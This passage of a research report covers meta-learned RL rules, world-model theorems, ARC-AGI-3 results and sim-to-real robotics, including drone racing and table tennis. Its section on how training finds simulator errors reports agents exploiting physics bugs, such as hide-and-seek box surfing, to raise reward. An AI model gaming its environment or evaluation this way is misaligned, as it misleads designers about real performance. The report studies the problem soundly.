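It is also uncertain how far the rule itself transfers. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that Disco103 matches or beats human-designed methods on Atari, Procgen and Crafter, but of these three, only Crafter was absent from its training. The paper also raises the question of what happens when the agent has to cooperate with a teammate that is also learning. Disco103 was developed in environments that stay the same while the agent learns, whereas a teammate changes in response to the agent. Gaspard asked whether people need to design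 the training games at all, and replaced them with 16 randomly generated neural networks that serve as environments. It is still unclear whether this can produce a competitive rule.

### Must a robust agent have a model of its world?

A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action, as MuZero's learned model does for moves in Go. A causal model also predicts the effect of changing one part of the world while leaving the rest alone. Two theoretical papers argue that any sufficiently general agent must have learned a model of this kind.

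Richens and Everitt, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), prove that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. The result holds for any training method and any type of network. In CoinRun, for example, an agent can score perfectly without distinguishing whether the coin or the wall produces the reward, as long as the two always appear together. If the agent also scores well wherever the designers move the coin, its behaviour must depend on that distinction.

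The formal result covers a simpler kind of task than CoinRun, in which decisions affect the reward without changing the rest of the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. "Robustly" is also a strong condition, because the agent must stay close to the best possible score under a large set of changes to the environment. The agent receives a description of each change.

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, considers new goals instead of new environments. The environment has fixed rules and a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent must pursue a large set of goals, including long sequences of steps, with a success rate close to the best possible. The theorem states that an observer could work out the approximate probability of each outcome of each action from this agent's choices.

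An agent's choices can reveal how likely an action is to work. For example, a lever might open a door on 70% of pulls, and the agent might have to pick one of two goals for the next ten pulls. If the choice is between "the door opens at most six times" and "at least seven times", a competent agent picks the second, which has a 65% chance. If the choice is between "at most seven times" and "at least eight times", it picks the first, which has a 62% chance. The point where it switches reveals that the lever works about 70% of the time. Offering goals for a hundred pulls would give a more precise estimate. An agent could not choose correctly every time unless its policy somehow contained this information.

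The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals. Such an agent can be optimal without containing the probabilities, because it only has to identify the best action at each moment. For the lever, it would only have to rank pulling above waiting.

These results show that an agent that is already robust or general must contain a model of its environment, but not that training in more simulated worlds will produce such an agent. The model is guaranteed to cover only the environment in which the agent is competent. It may be spread through the network in a form that nobody can read directly, since the proof in the 2025 paper recovers it from the agent's choices.

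A correct world model does not guarantee robustness either. KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go and still loses to ring attacks, because it incorrectly evaluates the positions its search reaches.

### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

Procgen's held-out levels have new layouts but familiar rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test. Its games are abstract, turn-based puzzles with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

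The score depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. An average person would therefore not get a perfect score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

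AI systems could barely play when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. The best score at release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similar results for those two models, but scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figure for Claude Opus 5, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the one for GPT-6 Astra.

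| Model | Score with the official standard set-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release, March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

Astra also has a much more widely quoted score of 99.9%, which comes from a different harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game, and it determines what the model can remember between moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and retains only what it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

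Memory makes a large difference in a game that a player has to figure out while playing. In July, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was losing its private reasoning after every action and, in long games, its record of early moves. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored 96.7% on its lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% on its highest setting with the Standard harness.

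The 99.9% is a real result for Astra with its own memory features, but the fair score to compare with March's 0.50% is 62.7%, because using the 99.9% would combine the effects of better models and a different harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but ARC Prize describes it as one of its own two methods for testing models. ARC Prize will report results from both methods, clearly labelled.

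Some systems score higher on the public demonstration games, which anyone can practise on. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100% on these games. Tycho builds an executable model of each game and tests it against what happens in play. Its score is not comparable with those in the table, which come from a separate set of games that ARC Prize does not publish in full.

Astra also learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter. Once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. Astra kept notes in a compact notation it made up for the game, recording the positions of objects, the rules that seemed to govern them and its planned next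 steps. These notes amount to a world model written in symbols, though we can't tell from them how much of the model's reasoning depends on them.

Astra and the other models in the table are language models, which learned from vast amounts of text before any reinforcement learning. None is a self-play agent like AlphaZero or an agent trained in simulated worlds like AdA. Their scores show that some AI systems can now cope with unfamiliar game worlds, but they are not evidence that practice in simulators produced this ability. ARC Prize also notes that its games are limited in two ways. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and their goals are closed-ended. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

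## Why do skills learned in a simulator fail in the physical world, and what helps?

Moving a policy from a simulator to a physical robot is like moving it to an unseen game level, but harder, because all the training levels simplified physics in the same way. Practising on more of them could not teach the policy what those simplifications left out.

Take a wheeled robot that drives towards a wall at 3 metres per second and should stop just in front of it. Once it brakes, it travels a distance of

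d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and μ, the friction coefficient, measures how well the tyres grip the floor. In a simulator with a friction of 0.8, d is 0.57 metres, so the robot learns to brake 0.57 metres from the wall. If the real floor has a friction of 0.6, the robot needs 0.76 metres. It hits the wall at 1.5 m/s.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish between how wrong a simulator is and how much a policy suffers from it. The first is the reality gap, which has two main parts:

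G_dyn = average of D(T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a)),

G_perc = average of D(O_sim(s), O_real(s)).

T(s, a) gives the probabilities of what happens after action a in situation s, and O(s) gives what the sensors report. D is any measure of how much two such predictions differ. The averages are over real-world situations and actions.

The performance gap belongs to a particular policy π:

G_perf(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

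where J is the average total reward that the policy collects.

Two equally inaccurate simulators can train robots that perform differently in the real world. Suppose one simulator sets the friction at 0.8 and another at 0.4, while the real value is 0.6. Both are wrong by 0.2, but the robot trained in the first brakes too late and crashes, while the robot trained in the second brakes 1.15 metres from the wall and stops 38 centimetres short of it. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact simulator is both unattainable and unnecessary, because a policy can transfer if it tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. They cite work in which a learned model that was most accurate in high-reward situations led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. In another study, choosing the simulator's settings by how well the robot performed worked better than choosing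 the most probable settings.

### Where simulators go wrong

Contact between objects is one of the largest sources of simulation error. Real materials deform under pressure, and two surfaces can quickly stick, slip and separate. To save computation, simulators usually reduce this to forces at a few points and replace detailed shapes with simpler ones. They also check for contact only at intervals. If the interval is 5 milliseconds, a fingertip moving at 1 m/s travels 5 millimetres between checks. A grip that holds a mug in the simulator may therefore slip on a real one.

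Most robot simulators also treat objects as rigid. A policy that learned to pick up rigid blocks may behave unpredictably with a sponge, which changes shape as the fingers close. The robot itself bends and vibrates under load, and its joints have slack.

Simulated motors typically deliver the requested force at once, as Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*. Real motors take time to respond, and the manufacturer's control software may filter or limit the command. If the braking robot's brakes respond 50 milliseconds late, it covers another 15 centimetres at full speed. A motor's maximum force also falls with battery voltage, which drops under heavy load and as the battery ages, so a jump that works on a fresh battery may fail later.

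Simulated sensor errors are often simpler than real ones. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, often returns no reading at the edges of objects, and its errors vary with the surface and the distance. Many simulators instead add the same simple random noise everywhere. A policy can learn to average out that noise and still fail when a real camera misses half of an object's edge.

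People are especially hard to simulate. Designers usually give simulated humans fixed paths and a few basic reactions. A delivery robot that trained among simulated pedestrians who always step aside might learn to drive straight at people.

### How training finds the errors

If these errors were random, a policy might encounter some that helped and some that hurt. Training makes matters worse because it rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. The score it tries to raise is

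J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + error(π),

and raising the error can be easier than raising real performance. Suppose an ordinary gait carries a robot 10 metres in both the simulator and reality, while another gait exploits a fault in the simulated floor and covers 14 metres in the simulator but 2 in reality. The learner will choose the second, even if the simulator is right about every other gait. This is also why a small average reality gap offers limited protection. The average covers situations that arise in the real world, but a trained policy may spend its time in exactly those where the simulator is most wrong.

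The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*) trained two teams by self-play in a simulated space with boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon responded by moving the ramps far away and locking them in place.

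The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. The program let an agent move by applying a force to itself, even when it was not touching the ground, so a seeker that grabbed the box beneath it could push itself and the box along together, like someone moving a cart by standing in it and pulling on the front. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

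Box surfing came from a design decision, but other tricks relied on errors in the simulated physics. Packt Hub reports that hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

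Nobody intended to put the hide-and-seek agents into robots, where these tricks would have failed. The problem is more serious when a robot tries to carry out the simulated plan. *AGILE* (2026), which describes a training workflow for humanoid robots, reports that among the main causes of failure during development were overly aggressive policies, which had learned motions that real motors could not follow.

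Designers often subtract reward for large or abrupt actions, which discourages the most extreme exploits. They can also run the robot slowly, so that delays and modelling errors matter less. Both measures reduce performance somewhat.

### Correcting the simulator

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system and adjust the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. They send the same commands to the real robot and the simulated one, record both, and change the simulator's settings until the movements agree as closely as possible. A usual measure of the remaining error over T steps is

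E = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²,

where s(t) is the position and motion at step t. For the braking robot, a few test stops would show that it slows by 5.9 metres per second every second, which means a friction of 0.6. After retraining with this value, it would brake at the right distance.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues had to correct the simulator's structure as well as its settings. In their earlier simulation of a humanoid hand, the last two joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, but on the real hand, as on a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends first. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this, then tuned the new model against recordings of the real hand. The new model improved performance significantly.

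Measurement cannot always identify the cause of a mismatch. If a block is harder to push than the simulator predicted, it may be heavier, have more friction, or both. If the simulator lacks the relevant physics, no setting will fix the mismatch. Engineers can then train a second network to predict the simulator's remaining errors and correct for them. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one such network that applies corrective forces to a simulated soft arm powered by air.

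### Domain randomisation and its price

Measurement still leaves some error, and a floor's friction can change when someone spills water on it. Domain randomisation prepares the policy for a range of conditions. The designer chooses which properties to vary and between what limits, and the simulator draws new values for each episode. The policy does not receive these values, so it has to find behaviour that earns a high reward on average across them.

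Suppose the braking robot trains with friction anywhere between 0.4 and 1.0. To be safe on the most slippery floor, it has to brake 1.15 metres ahead. It then stops safely on every floor in that range, including the real one, so nobody has to measure the real floor's friction. But on nearly all of these floors it brakes earlier than necessary, which makes it slower. With a friction of 1.0, for example, it could wait until 0.46 metres.

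This caution depends on the reward. Because training maximises the average reward, the robot will learn to brake at 1.15 metres only if the reward penalises a crash much more than a delay. If the penalty for crashing is small, the robot might settle on 0.92 metres, which would save time but lead to a crash on one floor in six, assuming every friction value in the range is equally likely.

The limits of the training range matter too. On a wet floor with a friction of 0.3, the robot needs 1.53 metres to stop, so it would crash despite its varied training. Extending the range down to 0.1 would cover that floor but make the robot brake 4.6 metres ahead everywhere. Da and colleagues also report that heavy randomisation can destabilise training, so a very wide range can stop a policy from learning at all.

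Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance a policy loses in exchange for robustness, using a simulated pendulum, in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* They varied the pendulum's mass, its length and gravity between 0.1 and 2 times their normal values. One policy received the true values and another did not. The table shows the average penalty, so lower is better.

| What varied | Policy that knew the values | Policy that did not |
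|---|---|---|
| Mass | 148 | 175 |
| Gravity | 280 | 355 |
| Length | 160 | 348 |
| All three | 384 | 575 |

Not knowing the mass made performance only slightly worse, while not knowing the length more than doubled the penalty. A single compromise policy loses little performance when nearly the same actions work for every value of the unknown quantity, but much more when the right action depends heavily on it.

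### Working out the physics from experience

A robot can partly avoid this drawback by estimating the missing number. The braking robot could tap its brakes early, measure how quickly it slows, and delay its main braking if the floor grips well.

Iannotta and colleagues built this into a policy by adding a second network, the context estimator. It condenses a set of recent steps, each with a situation, an action and what happened next, into a few numbers. The policy receives these numbers along with the current situation. They trained the estimator in three ways: to reproduce the simulator's true settings, to help predict the next situation, or only to help the policy earn more reward.

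They then tested the policies on a real robot arm that had to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target. Training covered box masses from 0.1 to 1 kilogram and table friction from 0.2 to 0.8. The real tests used three surfaces and four boxes, and a harder version also varied the box's centre of mass. The table compares ordinary randomisation with the estimator trained to help predict what happens next.

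| Success rate | Ordinary randomisation | With estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 93% | 99% |
| Real robot | 69% | 78% |
| Simulator, varied centre of mass | 68% | 78% |
| Real robot, varied centre of mass | 32% | 48% |

The estimator helped mostly by making the policy better in both simulation and the real world. In the first version, the performance gap between the two shrank only from 24 points to 21. The benefit also depended on the estimator's training. The policy using the estimator that learned to reproduce the true settings succeeded in 33% of the harder real tests, about the same as with ordinary randomisation. With only three training runs per method, the ranking of the three estimators is uncertain.

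A related technique uses information that is available in a simulator but not to a real robot, such as the exact friction under each wheel. Designers first train a "teacher" policy with this privileged information, which makes the task easier to learn. They then train a "student" policy to choose the same actions as the teacher using only realistic sensor readings. This step is called distillation. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a humanoid robot whose student policy learned to walk both by copying its teacher and by trial and error.

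The student can copy the teacher only as far as its sensors allow. A teacher given the floor's friction, 0.6, brakes at 0.76 metres. Before braking, the student cannot tell this floor from a slippery one, so it has to brake early or test the floor first. It can learn to do so through its own trial and error, but may not learn this from copying alone.

### Mixing in real data

All these methods can miss an effect that nobody thought to simulate. Real data includes such effects automatically, but collecting it takes robots, time and usually human supervision. Developers therefore often combine a small amount of real data with a large amount of simulated data.

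The simplest way to combine simulated and real data is to train on both at once, and Aljalbout and colleagues cite work showing that this helps camera-guided robots handle objects. Another method compares the simulator with real recordings and discourages the policy from learning in situations where the two disagree strongly. In a third, researchers train a first policy on real data, use it as the starting point for a teacher in the simulator, and then train a student on both simulated practice and the original real data.

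### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI tested domain randomisation on a five-fingered robot hand. In 2018 the hand learned, entirely in simulation, to turn a block to a requested orientation. Its designers had set the randomisation ranges manually over several months. For the 2019 version, Akkaya and colleagues automated this with a program that started training in a single simulated environment and widened the ranges as the policy succeeded. The policy learned much faster this way than when training started with wide ranges.

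They measured how many orientations in a row the hand reached before it dropped the block or ran out of time, up to 50.

| Policy | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original result | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy on the 2019 equipment | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
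| Automatic ranges, very long training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison, because they differ only in the randomisation. Automatic ranges made the real hand about five times as successful, even though that policy scored slightly lower in simulation. The simulated test used the hand-set ranges, which favoured the policy trained on them, so choosing by simulated score would have meant choosing the wrong policy. The last row is less clear evidence for randomisation, because that policy also had much more training. The new real-world averages come from only ten trials each, but the gap between 2.7 and 13.3 is several times the likely error in the first figure and nearly three times that in the second.

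The second row shows that a successful transfer can be fragile. Akkaya and colleagues had changed parts of the hand and the simulation since 2018, and the same policy lost most of its skill.

Randomisation was even more important for vision. A separate network estimated the Rubik's cube's orientation from three cameras. Without randomised images in training, its average error was 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, about as bad as guessing at random. With them, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality.

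The more famous result comes from OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), which reported that the hand solved the cube 60% of the time when this took 15 face rotations, and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles, which took 26. Even a small chance of failure at each rotation adds up over a long sequence. If every rotation were equally likely to succeed, these results would correspond to success rates of about 97% and 94% per rotation.

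An existing program, the Kociemba solver, worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy learned only how to turn them with the robot hand. *Cube Controversy* reports that critics accused OpenAI of overstating its claim, though Akkaya and colleagues do say in their paper that the main problem was sensing and control. To help with sensing, a motion-capture system tracked the hand's fingertips, and the cube either contained electronic sensors or had corners cut from its centre stickers so that the cameras could tell which way each face was turned.

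Even so, the hand coped with conditions it had never met in training, including wearing a glove or having two fingers tied together. Akkaya and colleagues found signs that its network used its memory to adjust to the hand's current behaviour during a trial. The network had apparently learned something like Iannotta and colleagues' context estimation without a separate network for it. VentureBeat put the training at 13,000 years of simulated experience.

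### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Seven years later, transfer works much better for some skills than for others. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes remarkable success with walking, including on uneven ground, and widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots. Policies trained in simulation often work on these robots without further training. The paper describes skilled manipulation of objects within a robot's hand, the kind of task OpenAI attempted, as still challenging and "not fully addressed". It attributes this mainly to the limits of touch sensors and motor models.

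Both problems matter more for a robot's hand than for its legs. A walking robot needs only a rough estimate of the force under each foot, and it can often correct a bad step with the next one. A hand has to apply small, precise forces through several moving contacts. If its motors push slightly harder than the simulated ones, the object can slip, and dropping it usually ends the attempt.

What has to be simulated probably matters too. For walking, it is mostly the robot's own body, which engineers can measure in advance, and a floor that barely deforms. Randomisation can cover much of the rest. A robot that handles objects also has to deal with the shape, weight, friction and softness of whatever it picks up. In Iannotta and colleagues' experiments, the robot only had to push a box across a table, but moving the box's centre of mass by up to 4 centimetres cut the success rate of ordinary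 randomisation by more than half.

Walking also remains unsolved, especially on two legs. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) still describes transfer to hardware as unreliable. A two-legged robot has many joints to coordinate, its feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground, and it cannot directly control every part of its motion. *AGILE* is more encouraging, since all five of its tasks, including standing up and dancing, worked on real humanoids. But the researchers judged these demonstrations by eye because they had no equipment to measure the robots' movements precisely.

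Opening a door combines both kinds of skill, because the robot has to keep its balance while it pulls on a handle. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) points out that earlier simulation-based work on doors and drawers often made the problem easier by using information a real robot would not have, simplifying the motors, or putting the robot on wheels.

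Researchers are now applying what they learned from walking robots to robotic hands. *Closing the Reality Gap* combines a fast simulation of touch sensors with measurements of how much force each motor produces for a given electric current. It also randomises the motors' behaviour to cover the remaining errors.

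## How well do simulation-trained machines perform in the physical world?

Robots that learned mostly in simulators have beaten champions at drone racing and professionals at table tennis. How much each win shows depends on which sensors the machine had, how well the humans could prepare and how many contests there were. Other well-known successes, in car racing and road driving, have so far taken place only in simulators.

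### Swift's races against champions

Drone racers fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates, wearing a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions. Swift had the same weight, shape and propulsion as the humans' drones and used only its onboard sensors and computer.

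Its control policy learned in a simulator from this reward at each step t:

reward = λ₁ · [d(t−1) − d(t)] + λ₂ · exp(λ₃ · δ⁴) + smoothness term − crash penalty.

Here d(t) is the distance to the next gate, so the first term rewards progress. The second term rewards keeping the gate in view, because δ is the angle between the camera's direction and the gate. The constants λ weight the terms. Training ran for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

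The researchers then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds under motion-capture cameras, which track its exact position from outside. They measured how far its movements differed from the simulator's and how far off its own position estimates were. They added models of both errors to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with realistic errors, a policy trained with domain randomisation instead of these error models could not complete a single lap.

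In 2022 the autonomous drone Swift raced three human champions on a 75-metre course with seven gates, where each of them had practised for a week. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Those 15 wins in 25 races do not prove that Swift was better, because a pilot with an even chance in every race would win at least 15 about one time in five. The lap times are stronger evidence. Swift flew the fastest race by half a second, and its laps were faster on average and more consistent, though the humans did not push for speed on every practice lap. Swift lost two of its ten lost races because it was slower, and the other eight because it hit a gate or its opponent.

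Part of Swift's advantage was physical. It took about 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, compared with 220 for expert pilots. At 22 metres per second, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. Swift also had motion sensors, while the pilots could not feel their drones accelerate. But the pilots had faster cameras, which captured 120 images per second to Swift's 30.

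Human pilots were more adaptable. They could keep racing after a crash if the drone still flew, which Swift had not learned to do, and they coped with changes in lighting that could make Swift fail. They could also slow down to protect a lead, which Swift could not do because it had no information about its opponent's position.

### Open competitions

In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held a drone competition in which the organisers, not the teams, chose the hall and the track and supplied the drones, each with a single camera. The hall had no motion capture, and teams could not measure the track precisely.

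The winning team came from Delft University of Technology. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's small policy network, which sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained it with domain randomisation, varying most of the drone's physical properties by 40% or 50% in most versions of the network. Domain randomisation worked here, although the randomised policy in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated tests had failed.

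The team flew several versions of the network and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable version succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights. Average times in the simulator closely matched those on the real track, but the simulator predicted crash rates much less well because it did not accurately reproduce the vision system's mistakes.

The Delft drone also beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent finished. The official results list no time for either side in the final. The two human pilots it met in the semi-final and final took between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds in the heats they finished, so the drone was faster. But the tournament had few races, and crashes decided the drone's races against humans. Two other AI teams lost to humans in the quarter-finals without finishing.

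In the next contest, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five heats to four. According to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Kim often let the drone take an early lead and flew clean lines until it made a mistake. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said the ability to recover was the difference between Kim and the drone, and that unfamiliar lighting and air disturbed by other drones could also cause failures. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues had listed crash recovery and lighting as weaknesses.

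The machines were still fast. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026) gives TII Racing's fastest lap as 12.032 seconds, with the Delft team second at 12.832. Kim won by finishing more reliably, and a best-of-nine final gave him more chances to do so than a single heat would have.

### Several drones on one track

A drone racing one opponent can mostly ignore that opponent after taking the lead. With more drones in the air, each has to avoid the others and the downward wind from their rotors. At the January event, four autonomous drones started a race together and only one completed the track.

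The Zurich group behind Swift has trained a policy for such races. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) used a league, as AlphaStar did. Three quarters of the time, the learner's opponents were past versions of itself. Otherwise, they came from 20 fixed policies, including four that had learned to fly alone and did not react to other drones. The simulator also approximated the airflow from the rotors. Training took 200 million steps, or about 27 hours on one GPU.

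Training against varied opponents made racing policies more reliable. In simulated races with four identical copies, policies trained alone had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Four policies that had trained together almost never collided, but when each raced copies of itself, they completed only about 60% of the race on average. They had learned to fly complementary lines, which failed when every drone chose the same one. The league-trained policy completed about 90% of races against its own copies, though this fell to 56% with eight drones, twice as many as in training. DORA had a problem similar to that of the four policies in Diplomacy, where conventions from one training run did not work with agents from another.

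On the real track, Geles and colleagues tested it alone, against copies of itself and against Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion:

| Race | Pilot | Flights | Average share of race completed | Best finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | AI | 13 | 100% | 16.07 s |
| Alone | Schaepper | 10 | 100% | 17.11 s |
| One AI and Schaepper | AI | 5 | 100% | 16.28 s |
| One AI and Schaepper | Schaepper | 5 | 53% | 17.09 s |
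| Three AIs and Schaepper | AI | 12 | 92% | 16.64 s |
| Three AIs and Schaepper | Schaepper | 4 | 58% | 25.78 s |

Schaepper never crashed when flying alone, but he often crashed when chasing faster drones. Geles and colleagues suggest that people take more risks when they are behind. Nine races with one pilot cannot show how common this behavior is.

The AI drones also received every drone's position and speed from motion capture, while Schaepper saw only his camera's view. Kaufmann and colleagues called this kind of comparison unfair in 2023, and two of them, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, also worked on the new races. The results show that league training can teach real drones to avoid each other at 22 metres per second. Calling the drones superhuman is harder to justify, because part of their lead may come from better information. Geles and colleagues list camera-based racing as a next step.

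### Ace at the table

A table tennis robot must respond to an opponent on every shot. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche, Maeda and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) describes matches that Sony AI's robot, Ace, played in April 2025 under international rules with licensed umpires. Ace won three of five matches against elite players, a level below professionals. It lost both its matches against professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, winning one of the seven games.

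Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace returned over 75% of balls spinning at up to 450 radians (about 72 turns) per second. It scored 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together scored eight that way.

Ace's equipment is highly specialised. Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, and three further camera systems follow it with movable mirrors to measure its spin. Sony built the eight-jointed arm for this task. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the whole system responds in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second crosses the 2.74-metre table in 137 milliseconds, so a person has to start moving before seeing the whole shot, while Ace can see much more of it before it has to move.

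The policy for rallies trained entirely in simulation and needed no further training on the robot. During training, a second network, called the critic, estimated how well the policy was doing. The critic received the ball's exact state, which is never available in a real match, while the policy received only realistic sensor readings. Using the critic's estimates, the policy learned to combine these readings and anticipate the ball's path. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, had not believed this would work on a physical robot.

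Real matches still shaped the training. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) explains that the policy practised on a collection of incoming shots, to which the team later added shots from matches against people, although Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, describes the robot as playing against itself. Stronger opponents also exposed faults in the simulator. When rallies became faster, the team discovered that its model overestimated air resistance, so smashes that landed on the simulated table flew past the end of the real one. The team used data from these matches, which simulation alone could not have provided, to improve the simulator and train a stronger robot.

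By early 2026 the team had enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors and made the robot more than 4 kilograms lighter. Ace's new serves came from a separate search in the simulator, followed by tests on the robot. The team had also changed this search to try each serve with varied ball tosses, which meant that far fewer serves failed in reality.

Sony reports these sessions against professionals:

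| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | External umpires | Ace's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao | women's 195 | no | 100% |
| 26 February | Shiomi | women's 32 | no | 75% |
| 4 March | Ono | men's 296 | no | 0% |
| 18 March | Shiomi | women's 32 | no | 100% |
| 18 March | Okano | men's 179 | no | 100% |
| 25 March | Kihara | women's 13 | yes | 100% |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | men's 99 | yes | 33% |
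| 25 March | Igarashi | men's 211 | yes | 50% |
| 21 April | Miu Hirano | women's 5 | yes | 100% |

These are company figures and are not part of the *Nature* paper. Five of the nine sessions were internal. Sony states that all matches followed official rules, but its list includes several games that ended 11–10, while international rules require a two-point lead. The matches were also short, at most three games each.

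Even with these reservations, Ace has clearly reached professional level. Hirano, who had won an Olympic team silver medal and reached the singles quarter-finals two years before the match, thought the robot could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The results fit her estimate for women better than her estimate for men, since Ace lost to a man whose best ranking was 296th and split its matches with one whose best was 211th. Hirano expected men with stronger serves or more power to break through its defence. Sony's own measurements show that Ace matches professionals' ball speed but not their most extreme spin.

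The players were also facing Ace for the first time, except Shiomi in her second session. Hirano found it hard to read because it showed no emotion and stood still before hitting. People may find weaknesses in Ace once they can study it, as they did with KataGo. Shiomi did no better three weeks later, but one returning player is little evidence, and the robot may have changed between sessions.

### Racing cars in a game and on a track

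Ace's critic came from an earlier Sony project, Gran Turismo Sophy, which raced cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), by Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, describes two team contests of three races each against four of the game's best human drivers. Sophy's team lost the first contest in July 2021 by 86 points to 70, and won the second that October by 104 to 52.

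Sophy competed in the same program it had trained in, so it faced no reality gap. The game also supplied the exact positions of the cars and the track, while a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. Full-size autonomous cars race too, including in a series run by A2RL, but they have no comparable published record of beating champions in multi-car races. In June 2026, Geles and colleagues still described fast coordination among several machines as largely confined to simulation, and gave car racing as an example.

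Almost five years after Sophy's win in a realistic game, there had been no equivalent success on the track. Drones have probably progressed faster partly because their mistakes do less harm. Geles and colleagues' drones weigh 220 grams and can hit a gate without endangering anyone. A real racing car's behaviour at the limit is also harder to simulate, because its tyres' grip changes with temperature and wear.

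### Road driving by self-play

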